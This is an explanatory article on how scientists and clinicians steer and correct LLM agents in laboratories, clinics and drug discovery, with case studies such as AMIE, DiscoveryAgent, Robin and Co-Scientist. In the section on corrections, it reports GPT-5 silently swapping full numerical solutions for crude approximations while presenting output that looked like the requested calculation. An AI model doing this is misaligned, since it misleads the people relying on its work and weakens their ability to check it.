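# Human steering and correction of AI agents in laboratories and clinics

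## What does it mean to steer or correct an AI agent in a laboratory or clinic?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text, including computer code, from patterns in its training text. An LLM agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as search, code or laboratory equipment. Scientists use these agents to read literature, analyse data, plan experiments and send instructions to instruments, and some clinics have begun to test them in interviews with patients. The agents make mistakes, and an early mistake in a long chain of steps can spoil much of what follows. In *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) give this as a main reason for keeping people involved, along with tasks that need deep expertise and the question of who is responsible for harm.

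A person can intervene only at certain moments in a workflow, called intervention points, when they can see what the agent proposes or has done and change what follows. Two recent trials show where these points occur in practice.

### A chemistry instrument and a clinic

The laboratory case comes from Toronto. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 limited use of a liquid chromatography-mass spectrometry machine, which separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. The chemists wanted to know which of six oxidants, at which dose, best turns a simple starting chemical into a dye. They prepared 28 small reactions in the wells of a plate. The agent chose which well to measure next, interpreted the results and ranked the oxidants. People could step in at five points:

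- Before the run, experimental chemists reviewed the set of reactions that the agent had proposed.
- The agent drafted limits for the run, covering its goal, the measurement method, the number of injections and the permitted wells. A researcher approved them and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. When the agent tried to submit an injection before that switch, the software refused.
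- About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved run, so the change went straight into the underlying record, outside the approval step.
- The researcher could stop the agent at any time but never did. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, in which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.
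- Afterwards, three organic chemists checked the agent's identification of the product, and a separate calculation from the same measurements reproduced its ranking.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, an agent that interviews patients by text chat. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent-care appointments at a Boston primary care practice chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 encounters and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. AMIE took each patient's history and offered a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually in order of likelihood.

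Before AMIE presented any diagnosis, it summarised what it had gathered and invited the patient to correct it. A physician watched every chat live on a shared screen, with instructions to interrupt if there was a risk of harm to anyone, marked distress, potential for clinical harm or a request from the patient to stop. The same physician then discussed the chat with the patient and corrected any errors. The clinician who was to see the patient then received the transcript and a summary. No physician had to stop a chat, but on three occasions the supervising physician added a remark, once because AMIE had described an operation the patient had already had as still to come.

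### Steering, correction and retraining

A person steers an agent when they influence what it does next by setting goals, choosing among options or adding information. The Toronto researcher who asked for every well was steering, because the agent had made no error and the researcher wanted fuller coverage than the original limit allowed. A person corrects an agent when they change something it got wrong in its plan, reasoning, records or output, as with the remark about the date of the operation.

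Steering and correction are harder to tell apart when the person's instructions were incomplete. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) built an agent that turns a plain-language request into a laboratory protocol, shown as a diagram the scientist can edit. They tested it on simulated laboratories. In one of 35 attempts at a colour-mixing experiment, the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, left out the step of fetching a beaker before mixing. A scientist who adds that step is plainly correcting the agent.

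A crystallisation protocol written with Claude Opus 4.6 is a less clear-cut case. The request named no objectives, and the agent designed the protocol to maximise yield alone, whereas the laboratory's existing version was also designed for purity and the rejection of impurities. When the agent had a tool for asking the scientist questions, it asked which objectives to use before it wrote the protocol. The scientist supplies the same information either way, but it steers the agent if it comes before the protocol is written and corrects the protocol if it comes later, when time and material may already have been used up.

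Steering and correction leave the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, unchanged, while retraining alters them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's outputs, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This benefits a later version of the model, too late to help with the current experiment or patient. *ScienceBuddy* (2026), which describes an interactive workspace for researchers, distinguishes revising the agent's working procedures while the model stays fixed from training the model further on records of its work. Some agents also store a person's corrections in memory and use them in later runs, so the corrections persist without changing the model.

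### What kind of feedback, how detailed, and when

Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research agents and the scientists who use them should be studied as one system. They compare existing agents by the type, granularity and phase of the human feedback each receives. This scheme comes from a survey by Zou and colleagues, which also describes the drawbacks of each option.

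| Dimension | Option | What the person does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Evaluative | Scores, ranks or accepts an output | Says little about what to change |
| Type | Guidance | Gives instructions, demonstrations or critiques | Depends on a clear specification |
| Type | Corrective | Edits or fixes the agent's work | Takes more effort |
| Granularity | Coarse | Judges a whole output at once | Hides particular errors |
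| Granularity | Fine | Addresses one step, passage or piece of code | Can burden the person |
| Phase | Before the task | Sets goals, limits and preferences | Needs the person's input up front |
| Phase | During the task | Responds while the agent works | Needs timely alerts and a responsive interface |
| Phase | After the task | Assesses the result | Cannot affect the completed task |

In these terms, the Toronto researcher's approval of the limits was guidance before the task, and the remark about the operation was fine-grained corrective feedback. After the Boston visits, clinicians also filled in a survey on whether AMIE had helped them prepare, which was coarse evaluative feedback given after the task. Evaluation alone doesn't steer or correct an agent, because marking a report as poor changes nothing until a person or an agent acts on the mark.

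Zou and colleagues list a fourth type, implicit feedback, which software infers from behaviour such as clicks. Emami and colleagues leave it out, which suits laboratories and clinics reasonably well, since a wrong guess about what a chemist or doctor meant could have serious consequences there.

### Four channels into an agent's work

Emami and colleagues sort research agents by the main channel through which human feedback enters.

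People most often correct an AI agent by reviewing its finished work. Kosmos, an agent from the company Edison Scientific, takes a research goal and a dataset from a scientist, works for up to 12 hours and returns three or four reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Every statement in a report links to the code or paper behind it, so a reader can check it. Scientists who assessed 102 statements from three reports found 79.4% of them accurate, but only 57.9% of those that combined or interpreted findings. Because this checking happens after the run ends, an early mistake may already have shaped the rest of the work.

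Other agents let people intervene between phases of the work. *The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) presents Denario, a research assistant with separate modules for ideas, literature, methods, analysis, writing and review. Each module's inputs and outputs are stored in text files, so a scientist who dislikes the proposed method can rewrite the file, and the analysis then uses the edited version. Several agents in this group offer only a checkpoint where the scientist can comment on a phase as a whole.

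People give feedback on the plan before the agent acts. *ORGANA* (2024) describes a robotic chemistry assistant that takes spoken or written instructions at the start of an experiment. In its user study, chemists spent 7.35 minutes giving written instructions or 4.27 minutes giving spoken ones, compared with more than 30 minutes doing the experiment by hand. The time saved depends on a sound plan, because the chemist is less involved once the robot starts.

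The last channel is interruption at any time. *ResearStudio*, by Yang and Weng, describes a research agent whose user watches each action on a web page and can pause the run, edit the plan or the code, and resume. FreePhDLabor, an example from Emami and colleagues, writes the user's correction into the agent's memory. A pause in FreePhDLabor takes effect only when the current step ends. This channel gives a person the most control but requires the most attention, since somebody has to be watching or the agent has to ask for help. In a small test by Emami and colleagues, an agent seldom asked for help unless told to ask at every step.

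The paper finds that most research agents leave people to set the goal, audit the work and approve it. Of the 19 systems in its main comparison, seven take feedback mainly on the finished product, and each of the other feedback channels accounts for four. Eleven systems mainly receive evaluations, and only three mainly receive corrections. Its authors chose the 19 systems themselves and argue for more human participation, so the counts are a rough guide to the field.

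Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 papers in *A Survey of Human-AI Collaboration for Scientific Discovery* and found people in more active roles. In one system, chemists replace faulty steps in a computer-generated synthesis route before laboratory work begins. In another, specialists mark events in a Mars rover's data so that the software raises fewer false alarms. But the survey included only papers about interactive systems or workflows, which made active roles likely, and its papers go back to 2015, well before LLM agents. It shows that closer collaboration is possible but provides little evidence of how common it is among today's agents.

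Emami and colleagues acknowledge that the four channels also overlap more than the sorting suggests. For example, the Toronto researcher could approve the plan, change it during the run, stop the agent and check the result.

### When an intervention helps

An intervention point only gives a person the opportunity to intervene. For the intervention to be useful, three conditions must be met, and each can fail separately: the person must notice the problem, the person must be able to act in time, and the agent must respond properly.

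The simplest reason people miss an agent's errors is that they haven't looked at its output. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned in the Boston trial, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. AMIE had no link to the clinic's record system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it. Clinicians who do read an agent's output may still miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The trial's supervising physicians warned of overreliance, and of doctors settling too early on a diagnosis AMIE had suggested.

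Software can also help people notice problems. During one *ORGANA* experiment, the robot alerted the user to a fault early enough to fix it, whereas a chemist working by hand in the same study left something out and discovered it only when analysing the data.

Correction is most urgent when an agent's results feed directly into its next action. In a closed loop, a system designs experiments, has them run, reads the results and designs the next ones. A self-driving laboratory is an automated laboratory in which software chooses experiments and machines carry them out. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes self-driving laboratories from older robotic ones, which repeat operations that people have fixed in advance, and warns that one false observation can distort later decisions. The Toronto trial closed only part of the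 loop because the agent chose measurements but people carried out all the reactions.

Correcting an agent late can also do more harm when the work is physical. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a false sentence is undesirable, but a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce material or put people at risk. One remedy is to make the agent wait for approval. The system that Angelopoulos and colleagues built lets the agent read data freely but requires the scientist to approve every operation that changes something. Someone must therefore be there to approve, which would have been awkward during the eight quiet hours in Toronto.

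A correction may fail even when the agent acts on it promptly. Two of the Toronto wells gave no usable data, and the agent flagged both as possible sample-transfer failures. After the last injection, the researcher asked the agent to measure both again. The agent resubmitted one, but the software refused the request because someone was operating the instrument directly. The log shows no further attempt on the other.

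When someone corrects an agent and the correction is right, the agent should apply it to everything that depends on it. Scientists and doctors also make mistakes, so the agent should not give up a right answer merely because someone has challenged it. Emami and colleagues describe a physicist's work with GPT-5 on a model of thermonuclear burn, where the physicist had to catch and reject crude approximations that had replaced full numerical solutions without notice. The output looked like the calculation the physicist had wanted, and only someone who knew what the full solution involved could tell the difference.

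## Do research agents do better when a scientist chooses the direction?

A scientist can leave the coding and analysis to an agent and still decide what it investigates next. Since 2025, a few studies have compared agents steered this way with agents that work alone. Their results range from no gain in scores to a large gain, and most of the studies compared only a handful of runs.

The most detailed comparison is in *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, November 2026), which describes a system for computational research. They argue that language models are better at well-defined analyses than at choosing hypotheses. They cite earlier studies in which models' research ideas looked more novel than experts' ideas when proposed, but were less feasible and lost that novelty once people carried them out. Their system therefore relies on hypothesis steering, in which a scientist selects,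 edits or replaces the next hypothesis between rounds of the agent's research.

### How DiscoveryAgent works

DiscoveryAgent has two nested loops. The inner loop tests a single hypothesis. A director agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, breaks the hypothesis into queries and sends them one at a time to other agents. One writes and runs code, one looks up quick facts on the web, and one compiles longer literature reports. Each returns a short report, which the director uses to choose its next query. In a genetics project, for example, the director requested six more checks for other explanations after an unexpected link appeared between one class of genes and inherited immune deficiencies. A reviewer agent criticises the work at set intervals. The inner loop ends when the director decides it has explored the hypothesis enough or reaches its query limit.

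The outer loop determines what the next round will test. A separate agent reads the findings so far and proposes several hypotheses, each with a justification and a plan. The scientist can accept one, edit it, ask for revised or new proposals, or write a different hypothesis. They can also add general guidance, such as avoiding causal language. The director then works alone until the round ends. In autonomous mode, the proposing agent sends a single hypothesis straight to the director.

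DiscoveryAgent clears the director's conversation after each round, so later rounds depend on two kinds of memory. Empirical memory is a written report of findings. One agent merges each round's results into the report, another marks passages to shorten and rates the risk that each cut would lose technical detail, and a third makes only the low-risk cuts. Procedural memory documents the code so a new coding session can reuse earlier work.

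The proposed hypotheses start from the empirical memory, so a mistake in that memory can misdirect the next round. Before choosing, the scientist can question an audit agent, which searches the full trace (the stored record of steps, code, data and intermediate conclusions) for answers.

### The protein experiment

Queen and colleagues compared the two modes on a standard biology problem, predicting how changes to a protein's amino acids affect what it does. The data came from ProteinGym, a collection of 217 laboratory assays, each measuring many variants of a protein. Both runs could train models on 555,501 measured variants. The researchers then scored the models on 140,810 other variants, with changes at different positions in the same proteins.

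The score was Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well a model puts variants in order. It suits this collection because the assays measure different things, from a protein's abundance to the growth of a whole organism. For each variant, take the difference *d* between its rank in the model's predictions and its rank in the measurements. With *n* variants and no ties, the correlation is

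$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 for a perfect ordering, −1 for a reversed one, and about 0 for an unrelated one. If a model orders four variants correctly except for swapping the top two, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.8.

The steered run's model had a median correlation of 0.551 across the 217 assays, compared with 0.531 for the autonomous run's model. The steered model did better on 134 of the assays, and the average difference was 0.038. Among 113 methods, including 106 reference predictors from ProteinGym, the steered model ranked second and the autonomous one third.

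The scientist's advice changed the kind of model the agent built. In the autonomous run, the agent took scores from existing protein models, which had not been trained on these assays, and worked out how much weight to give each. In the steered run, the scientist, who had experience in protein modelling, guided the agent towards modelling the effects of mutations directly. The agent then trained a new model on the assay measurements, using 98 features that included scores from an existing protein model, chemical changes, related sequences and protein structure. The new model could learn how these features interact, which plausibly explains some of the gain.

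The reported p-value of 0.00062 comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between the two models' correlations on each assay, ranks these differences by size, and checks whether those favouring one model outweigh those favouring the other by more than chance would produce. The result is good evidence that one finished model predicts better than the other on assays of this kind.

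The comparison is much weaker evidence about steering, because the methods describe only one steered run and one autonomous run. The 217 assays show how the two models' performance varies from protein to protein, but not how much the outcome would vary if the agent started again or a different scientist gave the advice. A second autonomous run might have found the same modelling approach, and another scientist might have suggested a worse one.

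The two runs differed in more than the scientist's involvement. In the autonomous run, the agent that wrote the code used Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the steered run, it used the larger Claude Opus 4.6 for rounds 0 to 7, then switched to Sonnet for the last three rounds and a final step that combined the results. The steered run's query limit also rose from 10 to 15 per round near the end. A simpler coding agent in the same study had a median correlation of 0.530 when it used Opus and 0.505 when it used Sonnet. This gap between models was not statistically distinguishable from chance, but it is slightly larger than the gap between the steered and autonomous runs.

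Queen and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that they cannot attribute the gain to steering alone because the models and budgets also differed. In their introduction, they are less careful and present the result as support for scientist-led research.

Even with matched models and budgets, the comparison would not show whether the scientist needed to step in between rounds. The published account emphasises one piece of advice, to model mutation effects directly, which a scientist could have put in the original instructions. To test this, researchers would need several steered and several autonomous runs, plus autonomous runs that began with the same advice.

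### Sixteen rounds in astronomy

DiscoveryAgent can also do well without a scientist when the goal is fixed and easy to measure. In an autonomous run, with Opus 4.6 as director and Sonnet 4.5 writing the code, it built a classifier for stars whose brightness varies. The classifier averaged 86.23% accuracy across seven types of star, compared with 83.56% for a model that used features designed by experts.

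The longer projects had less settled goals. An astrophysicist steered DiscoveryAgent through 16 rounds to build a model that estimates redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that astronomers use to judge its distance. After an exploratory first round, the scientist supplied every hypothesis. Early attempts at advanced methods mostly failed. In round 6, a small network using only five measurements of brightness and colour beat early models meant to improve such estimates with images. In round 9, the agent introduced a design that combined both kinds of data, and later rounds refined it. By the end, the agent had trained 190 configurations.

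When the researchers retrained the best design on a separate sample, it had a 97.1% chance of ranking a randomly chosen nearby galaxy above a randomly chosen distant one. The figure for an earlier published classifier was 95.1%. But nobody ran the project without the astrophysicist, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from steering and how much from trying 190 configurations or combining images with brightness measurements.

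The scientists' own accounts show more clearly what they contributed. The astrophysicist had to keep reconsidering whether the main aim was to identify nearby galaxies or estimate redshift accurately, since progress on one did not always help the other. In a seven-round study of home insurance, an economist repeatedly had to stop the agent from turning descriptive findings into causal claims. Benchmark scores would probably not reflect such improvements.

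### Feedback after every stage

Schmidgall, Su and colleagues tested broader human involvement in *Agent Laboratory* (January 2025), a system that turns a researcher's idea into a machine-learning paper. In autonomous mode, the person supplies only the idea. In co-pilot mode, they also review each stage, such as the literature review or the experiments, and either let the agents continue or have them repeat the stage with notes. The notes can cover methods and writing as well as direction.

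Outside reviewers scored the papers on criteria from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The co-pilot papers were produced with OpenAI's o1-mini at every stage except the literature review. Schmidgall and colleagues compared the co-pilot scores with the average for autonomous papers from three models, but the scores for the autonomous o1-mini papers are a closer match.

| Criterion | Co-pilot, o1-mini | Autonomous, o1-mini | Autonomous, three models |
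|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (out of 10) | 4.38 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.75 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Soundness (out of 4) | 2.38 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 2.63 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Presentation (out of 4) | 2.88 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2.25 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Contribution (out of 4) | 2.13 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The co-pilot papers scored higher overall, mainly because reviewers found them sounder and clearer. Scores for significance and contribution, where a better choice of direction should matter most, hardly changed. Researchers freely chose the topics for half of the co-pilot papers, but the overall gain doesn't depend on those papers. The other half, on topics from the list used for the autonomous runs, averaged 4.5. All of these averages are well below 5.85, the average for papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2024.

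The researchers who steered the agents rated their own papers 2.38 out of 5 for experiment quality and 3.75 for usefulness. PhD students who read the autonomous o1-mini papers had given those papers 3.2 and 4.3. The lower ratings don't show that steering made the experiments worse, because the raters were different and the researchers steering the agents had a particular project in mind. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the difficulty of getting the agents to do exactly what the researchers wanted.

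Some later comparisons use an AI judge, which makes their scores harder to trust. In the Agent Laboratory study, automated reviewers gave the autonomous papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave them 3.8. In *PaperClaw*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude score one autonomous paper and one human-steered paper on a different topic. Both papers score 7.0 in the text, but the autonomous paper scores 6.5 in the table. Another autonomous run stalled before it measured anything, and its draft scored 3.0. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering mainly helps the weakest runs, which is plausible, but their comparison includes no steered version of the stalled project.

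Research agents may do better when people intervene selectively than when they oversee every step. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) compares seven levels of human involvement and reports an accept rate of 25% with full autonomy, 87.5% when people intervened at a few important decisions, and 50% when they oversaw every step. The increase from 25% to 87.5% is the largest reported benefit from steering. However, all three rates are multiples of one eighth, so each group may have had as few as eight papers. If so, targeted intervention had only three more accepted papers than constant oversight.

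*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey from the same month, also concludes that the most reliable way to use research agents is in collaboration under human control. This conclusion is an expert opinion about many kinds of system. The randomised study it cites tested the reverse arrangement, in which a language model gave feedback to human peer reviewers.

### A change of direction without a higher score

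Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, found no clear gain in scores from outside direction. Their agents looked for better ways to train a simulated four-legged robot to get past obstacles. One version consulted a stored profile of a researcher's preferences whenever it had to choose a direction, such as which experiment to run next. The other left those choices to the agents. The profile stayed fixed during the run, so it was a limited substitute for a scientist who can learn from the results.

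The version without the profile produced the best trained controller, with a weighted success rate of 90.96%, compared with 88.48% for the best controller trained with the profile. The version with the profile reached 92.43% by adding a filter that adjusted the robot's movements after training, but the researchers chose the filter's setting using the same test conditions that produced the score. In both versions, roughly three quarters of the hypotheses proved false.

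The profile changed what the agents explored. Only the agents with the profile tried improvements after training, and they passed lessons between parallel lines of work. Without it, agents in seven lines of work separately diagnosed the same weakness in their training examples before one of them fixed it. But the approaches favoured in the profile led to the failures that used the most resources.

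This comparison also has confounding factors. A different researcher operated each version. Both versions also followed rules that already reflected the profile's main preferences, including stating in advance what result would disprove each hypothesis, so the profile might have made more difference to a less structured system.

The value of steering may also change as models improve. The protein experiment used models older than the Claude Opus 5 that ran the Toronto instrument. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (September 2026), a case study on retrieving telecom tickets, reports that agents often needed human "babysitting" to get through operational problems. It also says that newer agents may outperform human researchers without such help, but that its comparison of human-led and autonomous research was not controlled. The autonomous agents started with data, code, tests and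 earlier solutions that people had prepared, so people had already set much of the direction.

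## How do scientists direct agents in drug discovery?

Scientists direct agents in drug discovery largely by deciding which of the agents' ideas to test and how to test them. An agent that works only with data can test a new idea by running more code, but in drug discovery somebody has to grow cells, add a compound and measure what happens. A laboratory can do this for only a few of the ideas an agent produces.

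A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule or process in the body that a drug could act on. Chemists then design, make and test compounds, and analyse the results before designing the next batch. The tests, called assays, might measure whether a compound kills cancer cells or blocks a protein. Agents can now make proposals at every stage.

| Stage | What the agent proposes | What the scientist decides |
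|---|---|---|
| Target | Disease mechanisms or proteins to act on, with supporting literature | Which disease to study, and whether the target is worth pursuing |
| Compounds | A ranked list of existing drugs, or new structures with predicted properties | Which compounds to buy or make |
| Assay | A test and the cells to use in it | Whether the test reflects the disease, what the laboratory can run, and at what dose |
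| Interpretation | An analysis, an explanation and follow-up experiments | Whether the analysis is sound, and whether to continue |

*A Framework for Autonomous AI-Driven Drug Discovery* describes an agent that received a one-sentence request for a new cancer target in the Wnt pathway, a set of signals that helps control cell growth. In under ten minutes, the agent ran four searches of biological data and proposed three targets. It could then choose its next search or follow a scientist's instruction. The scientist still has to decide whether any of the three targets deserves months of laboratory work.

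General-purpose models often lack the knowledge needed to choose an assay, according to Srijit Seal, who builds toxicology agents at Human Chemical. In a 2026 interview with Raminderpal Singh, he gave the examples of which assays regulators accept and which laboratory results other groups can reproduce. Seal has an interest in this argument because his company builds specialised alternatives, but two projects with laboratory results also show how much the choice of assay matters.

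### Robin and a drug for blindness

*Nature* published papers on FutureHouse's Robin and Google's Co-Scientist in May 2026, about a year after their first preprints. Both teams say a scientist would always remain involved, according to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Both systems looked mainly for new uses for existing compounds, so the teams did not have to invent and make new ones.

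*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, also called Robin, that starts from the name of a disease. OpenAI's o4-mini writes questions about the disease, and a literature agent answers them from published papers. Robin then proposes ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with an assay. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares the proposals in pairs, and a statistical model uses the results to rank them. Robin repeats the process to rank 30 drugs that might work in the top-ranked assay. After the experiment, an agent called Finch analyses the data, and Robin uses the findings to propose more drugs.

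The team applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping the cells behind the retina engulf more material, a process that falters in the disease. In the first round of tests, a compound called Y-27632 increased this uptake. In the second, the strongest drug was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

That result depended on several human choices:

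- The researchers chose the disease.
- Experts compared pairs of Robin's drug proposals, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used their preferences to write the judge's instructions. The experts had therefore influenced the ranking before anyone picked a drug from it.
- The researchers tested the top five candidates in the first round and ten drugs in the second.
- Robin suggested either cells from patients or a standard laboratory cell line. The researchers used the cell line.
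- Robin suggested measuring how well the cells engulfed fragments of light-sensing cells. The researchers used fluorescent beads instead because they were available.
- The researchers took one dose for each drug from earlier studies, and used the highest when they found several.
- People ran all the assays, prepared the genetic data for analysis and wrote the prompts that told Finch what kind of analysis to do.

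Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) write in FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". Robin did supply the mechanism and the drugs, but the researchers' choices affect what the result means. They tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20 micromolar, so ripasudil may have done better only because the cells received five times as much. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

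Finch's interpretation of the data also needed a human check. Finch calculated that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, but a scientist analysing the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The scientist also subtracted background fluorescence, but there was too little of it to explain the gap. The DeepLearning.AI article *put the lab in the loop* gives Finch's figure as 1.89-fold, much closer to the scientist's. All three figures show an increase, but the difference between 7.5 and 1.75 would matter to a company deciding whether to invest in the drug.

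The experts were not very consistent. When they saw the same pair of drug proposals twice, they chose the same one 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude chose the same one 88% of the time. This makes Claude's ranking more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, because it could be repeating the same mistakes.

Robin's idea was less novel than the announcement might suggest, because its literature search had found a paper in which Y-27632 improved uptake in cells from human donors. However, nobody had proposed such drugs for dry macular degeneration on that basis. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's developers acknowledged that the discovery was not yet a bold, novel leap and needed further validation.

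### Co-Scientist and leukaemia

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of several agents running on Gemini 2.0. The agents generate hypotheses, criticise them, and enter them in a tournament of simulated debates. Other agents combine or refine the winners. A scientist sets the goal and, while the system works, can revise that goal, review individual hypotheses or enter their own in the tournament. The scientist then chooses from a ranked list.

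An agent may produce better ideas when scientists give it their own to revise. Co-Scientist revised experts' best guesses on 15 biomedical questions, and the revised versions eventually scored higher than the ideas it had produced alone. However, the scores came from Co-Scientist's own tournament, so they don't show that the revised ideas were more likely to be true.

The main laboratory test was a search for drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Again, people made many of the decisions:

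- The team chose the disease and restricted the main search to a list of 2,300 approved drugs.
- The team kept only drugs that Co-Scientist had rated highly and whose target genes appeared essential to the cancer cells in a public database.
- Oncologists reviewed 30 leading candidates and chose five to test. They favoured drugs that act on several processes linked to relapse and resistance.
- For a separate search, the team asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three.
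- A clinical expert helped to choose the cell lines, with Co-Scientist supplying part of the rationale.
- People carried out the assays, with support from a team at Signios Biosciences.

Three of the first five drugs (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) inhibited leukaemia cells. Of the three drugs with no earlier evidence, only KIRA6 had a clear effect. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that halving the viability of a non-leukaemia cell line took 180 nanomolar of KIRA6, 18 times the 10 nanomolar needed for one leukaemia line. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, far more than the non-leukaemia line. KIRA6 might therefore suit one form of the disease, but doses high enough to affect those two lines would probably harm other cells too.

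The team also tested seven drug combinations from Co-Scientist. Five had a greater combined effect than expected in one leukaemia cell line and three did in another, but only two did consistently in both. In a liver project, experts chose three of Co-Scientist's top-ranked targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature lab-grown liver tissue.

Setting the goal for the leukaemia project took a clinician less than an hour, and reviewing the candidates took about three hours. A few hours of an expert's time can prevent wasted work. In a related review of cancer proposals, for example, an oncologist rejected drugs such as pamidronate, which had been linked to better outcomes in patients whose cancer had spread to bone. The oncologist recognised that the benefit came mainly from fewer fractures and other bone problems, not from any effect on the cancer.

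Neither project shows whether the scientists chose better than the agent would have. Robin's researchers took the top five drugs from its ranking, while the oncologists applied their own criteria to Co-Scientist's list. Neither team ran comparable tests on the other 25 of its 30 candidates, some of which might have worked better.

### Everyday requests at AstraZeneca

Most work in a drug company involves much smaller decisions. *A Demonstration of an LLM-based Multi-agent System for Drug Discovery* (Saigiridharan, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that AstraZeneca built for its own scientists. A supervising agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, passes each request to one or more of four other agents, which design and score compounds, plan how to make them, analyse data files, and handle small jobs such as finding a drug's chemical structure.

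A chemist might ask for molecules similar to the cancer drug Gleevec but less soluble in fat. One agent looks up Gleevec's structure, and another uses AstraZeneca's design software to generate variants. The chemist can then tighten the limits or ask how to make a promising variant. The system can also find records of similar reactions, which the chemist can use to check the synthesis plan.

To evaluate the system, Saigiridharan and colleagues wrote test questions typical of users' requests and listed, in order, the tools each question should trigger. They replaced the tools' outputs with fixed ones so that only the agents' behaviour could vary, then compared the sequence of tools the agents used with the expected one. This method can detect that an agent skipped the structure search, but not that it suggested a useless molecule. The team was still building an automated judge for the final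 answers, and the paper reports no success rates.

Scientists also influenced what the system could do. A core group of users said that these functions alone would not support their daily work, so the developers added a tool that compares compounds differing by one small change. They also planned links to several internal databases.

### Dividing the choice between an expert and an algorithm

He, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments*, directly measured whether experts and software choose better together. Their method is a formal model of shared choice, not an LLM agent, because no part of it sets goals, plans or uses tools. It includes a language model trained on protein sequences, but only to turn each molecule into numbers.

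The aim is to find as many peptides (short chains of amino acids) as possible that meet several requirements, with a fixed number of tests per round. In He and colleagues' experiment, each round had three steps:

1. The algorithm recommended 50 peptides that it predicted would succeed and 50 about which it was most uncertain.
2. An expert chose 50 of these 100 to test. In some rounds, the expert could also add others.
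3. The algorithm learned from the results for the tested peptides and made new recommendations.

The uncertain peptides are there because testing them can improve later predictions. The algorithm uses a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single set. The researchers can therefore sample *M* versions of the network and see how much they disagree. If version *j* predicts the value $y_j(x)$ for peptide *x*, and the average prediction is $\bar{y}(x)$, the model uncertainty is

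$$\sigma_m(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(y_j(x)-\bar{y}(x)\right)^2}$$

The method estimates data uncertainty separately. This is the noise in the measurements themselves, which more training data can't remove.

Suppose a laboratory can test two of five peptides, and three versions of the network predict each peptide's activity on a scale from 0 to 1. In this simplified example, the algorithm recommends the two peptides with the highest average prediction and the two with the highest model uncertainty.

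| Peptide | Three predictions | Average | Model uncertainty | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.08 | Predicted success |
| B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.00 | Predicted success |
| C | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Uncertainty |
| D | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | Uncertainty |
| E | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | Not recommended |

An algorithm that used only the network's predictions would test A and B. But the expert suspects B would break down too quickly in the blood, and chooses A and C. If C's measured activity is 0.9, training on that result raises the network's predictions for peptides like C. Because B isn't tested, nobody finds out whether the expert was right to reject it.

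He and colleagues report that their method was at least twice as efficient at finding promising peptides as experts or algorithms alone. In another test, experts first picked 100 peptides and the algorithm chose 50 of them. Reversing the order, so that the algorithm narrowed the field and the expert chose last, improved performance by more than 50%. Their explanation is that a person can't search all the possible peptides but can add useful knowledge once the list is short.

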